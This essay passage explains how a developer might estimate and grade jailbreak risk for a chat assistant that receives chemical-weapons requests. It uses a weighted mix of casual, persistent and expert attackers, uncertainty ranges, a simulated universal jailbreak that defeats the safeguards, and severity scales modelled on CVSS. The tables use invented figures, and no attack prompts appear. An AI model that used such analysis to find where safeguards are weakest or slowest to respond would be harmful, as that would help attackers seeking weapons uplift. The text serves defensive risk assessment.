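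This example covers one context, requests about chemical weapons sent to a public chat app in December 2026 with its filters and bans active. An attempt is one user's whole effort to get one request answered, however many messages that takes. The rates and shares in the table are invented. For comparison, Gray Swan's stored chemical attacks succeeded 1.4% to 5.7% of the time against three models released in November.

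| Attacker | Success rate | Share of attempts | Successes per 100 attempts | Share with more experts | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45 | 86% | 0.43 |
| Persistent | 10% | 9% | 0.90 | 9% | 0.90 |
| Expert | 60% | 1% | 0.60 | 5% | 3.00 |
| All | | 100% | 1.95 | 100% | 4.33 |

For the same assistant, the overall success rate is 1.95% with the first mix of attackers and 4.3% with the second. Experts make only 1% of the attempts in the first mix but account for 31% of the successes, and their share of the successes rises to 69% in the second.

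Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic, called *direct standardisation*, to compare death rates in towns whose residents differ in age. They get the ages from a census, but there is no equivalent count of jailbreakers. A developer could estimate the shares of casual, persistent and expert jailbreakers by auditing its logs, but it would have to infer skill from behaviour, and careful experts may look like ordinary users. The success rates could come from tests with stored public templates for the casual group, contests for the persistent group and paid specialists for the experts, provided that all the tests used the same requests, judge and safeguards.

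### A range instead of a single number

Each of these inputs is uncertain. Suppose the developer's 90% ranges are as follows, with casual users making up the rest of the attempts:

| Input | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Casual success rate | 0.5% | 0.25% to 1% |
| Persistent success rate | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Expert success rate | 60% | 43% to 84% |
| Persistent share of attempts | 9% | 4.5% to 18% |
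| Expert share of attempts | 1% | 0.33% to 3% |

The overall rate is 0.6% with every input at its lowest value and 6.9% with every input at its highest. All five inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so this range is too wide. A program can instead draw a random value for each input from its range, calculate the overall rate and repeat this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 90% of the results will lie between roughly 1% and 4%.

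Treating the three groups' success rates as independent is a generous assumption. If one lenient judge graded all three groups, all three rates would be too high, so the program should sample them jointly. The range then widens towards the two extremes.

Better data on who attacks the product would narrow the estimate more than further red teaming, which could narrow it only a little. Even if the developer knew all three success rates exactly, the uncertainty about the shares alone would leave a range of about 1.3% to 3.5%.

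### Why the estimate expires

Even an accurate estimate can be wrong a month later. Suppose an expert publishes a technique that works 60% of the time, and a tenth of casual attempts then use it. The casual success rate rises from 0.5% to about 6.5% and the overall rate from 1.95% to 7.3%, although the assistant and the people are the same. A new model version doesn't necessarily stop such a technique from working, as Struppek and colleagues found with DeepSeek.

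Other changes lower the rate. If bans stopped persistent users early and halved their success rate, the overall rate would be 1.5%. Updates to the model or its filters can raise or lower all three rates at once.

Attackers' reactions can make the rate misleading as well as out of date. For example, stronger refusals might discourage casual users, so that 60 of every 100 attempts no longer take place. If the remaining 40 attempts produce 1.65 successes, where the original 100 produced 1.95, the success rate roughly doubles from 1.95% to 4.1% even though fewer jailbreaks succeed. A developer tracking only the rate would conclude that the safeguards had become worse.

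Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer repeat the estimate throughout deployment. If the forecast risk approaches *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. They call the month an arbitrary placeholder for the time a real developer would need. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Novices already at work keep their progress and continue at the faster, unprotected pace. With the example's parameters, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold.

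That margin exists because the imagined attack takes a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues point out that a month would be too slow for an attack that takes days. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try, which seems doubtful if it is in the news. And someone has to hold the developer to the deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe developers who listen to reports of jailbreaks but set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't guarantee they will act.

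### Probabilities against attackers who adapt

Some of these difficulties suggest a more basic objection, that a probability of success against an adaptive attacker means very little. An insurer can estimate next year's floods from past ones because floods don't adapt to flood defences, whereas attackers look for an assistant's weakest point. Suppose only one of 100 known techniques works against an assistant. Someone who picks a technique at random has a 1% chance of success, but someone who has heard which one works, or who tries them all, will succeed. On this view, the assistant has no jailbreak probability of its own, and the 1% reflects only what the first attacker knows. Publishing the figure may also change it by showing attackers where to concentrate.

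The usual reply is that the estimate is conditional on the kind of attacker, the version tested, the attacker's budget and the date. Such an estimate can be enough to choose between two options, even if nobody believes the exact figure. For example, a developer might be able to replace its safeguards with a set that casual users beat 1% of the time, persistent users 5% and experts 40%. The overall rate would fall from 1.95% to 1.75% with the first mix of attackers, and from 4.3% to 3.3% with the second. If there are always nine persistent attempts for every expert one, the new safeguards do better whenever casual users make up less than about 93% of attempts. The developer's best guess is 90%, which is close enough to that threshold that it would be worth checking the logs before switching.

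In the safety case, the developer assumes that the safeguards could fail completely and asks whether there would be time to respond before the risk exceeded *T*. The developer therefore doesn't have to estimate the probability that someone will invent a new universal jailbreak, which would be the hardest number to defend, but still has to forecast how quickly novices could exploit the failure.

The reply is convincing for comparisons and for short periods under regular testing. It doesn't support a claim such as "the chance of a serious jailbreak next year is one in a million", which depends on techniques that don't yet exist and people no test has sampled. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though generally more helpful than no model, and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to its details. Replacing every uncertain value with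 a pessimistic one would not fully solve this, because it would cause repeated false alarms that burden developers unnecessarily.

### Severity beside frequency

A success rate counts every successful jailbreak equally, however much harm it does. Suppose that in the chat app, an expert's success does 100 times as much harm as anyone else's, perhaps because experts are better able to use the answers. Raising experts' share of attempts from 1% to 5% would then multiply the total harm by almost five, while the success rate would only slightly more than double.

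In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale for grading individual jailbreaks, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). The scale would rate the capability an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

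Anthropic had already published a more detailed draft for cybersecurity by early July, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Its levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. Four scores add up to the level:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
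| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique |

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

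Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A test that only counted successes would record one in both cases.

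The CJS scale combines severity with likely popularity, because it includes ease of weaponization and discoverability, which largely determine how many people will use a jailbreak. A developer who multiplied the CJS level by the observed number of successes would therefore count popularity twice. Software security separates severity from likelihood of use more clearly. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in both CVSS and EPSS, a separate system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the near future. To calculate expected harm from jailbreaks, a developer would likewise need a separate measure of harm per success and would take the frequency from tests and logs.

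A combined score is better suited to deciding which jailbreak to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* reports that the Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, which can include jailbreaks. A common scale could help them, and it could also help outside researchers, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers often dispute how severe a reported jailbreak is. Researchers and developers might still disagree about the scores, but they would have to say whether the dispute was about the capability gained or about how easily others could repeat the attack.
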